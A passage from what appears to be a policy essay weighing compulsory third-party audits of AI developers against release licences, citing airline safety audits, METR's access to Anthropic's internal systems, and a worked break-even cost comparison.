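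Audits without a veto let a company release its product while outsiders check its safety work. Airlines provide encouraging but weak evidence that audits improve safety. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Safer airlines may be more willing to join, so the difference may not be entirely due to the audit.

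An auditor's access limits how good an audit of an AI developer can be. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of an internal Anthropic report for the evaluation organisation METR. They had only the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. A law could require developers to give such access and bar them from blocking publication.

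Auditors with that access could examine models that a company never plans to release, which a release licence would miss. Without a veto, though, they could not stop the release of a model they found dangerous. The developer would also have less reason to pay for thorough tests, since its sales would not depend on the results. The lack of a veto matters most for open weights, because if a critical report is published a month after release, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

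The break-even rule can help regulators choose between these tools if they compare each one with the next cheapest. Suppose compulsory audits would cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.9 percentage points and cost $2 billion, while a licence would cut it by 1.2 points and cost $10 billion. Each passes the test on its own. But the licence would prevent only $3 billion more in expected damage a year than the audits and cost $8 billion more, so the audits are the better choice. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the licence would prevent an extra $30 billion in expected damage a year and be worth the additional cost.
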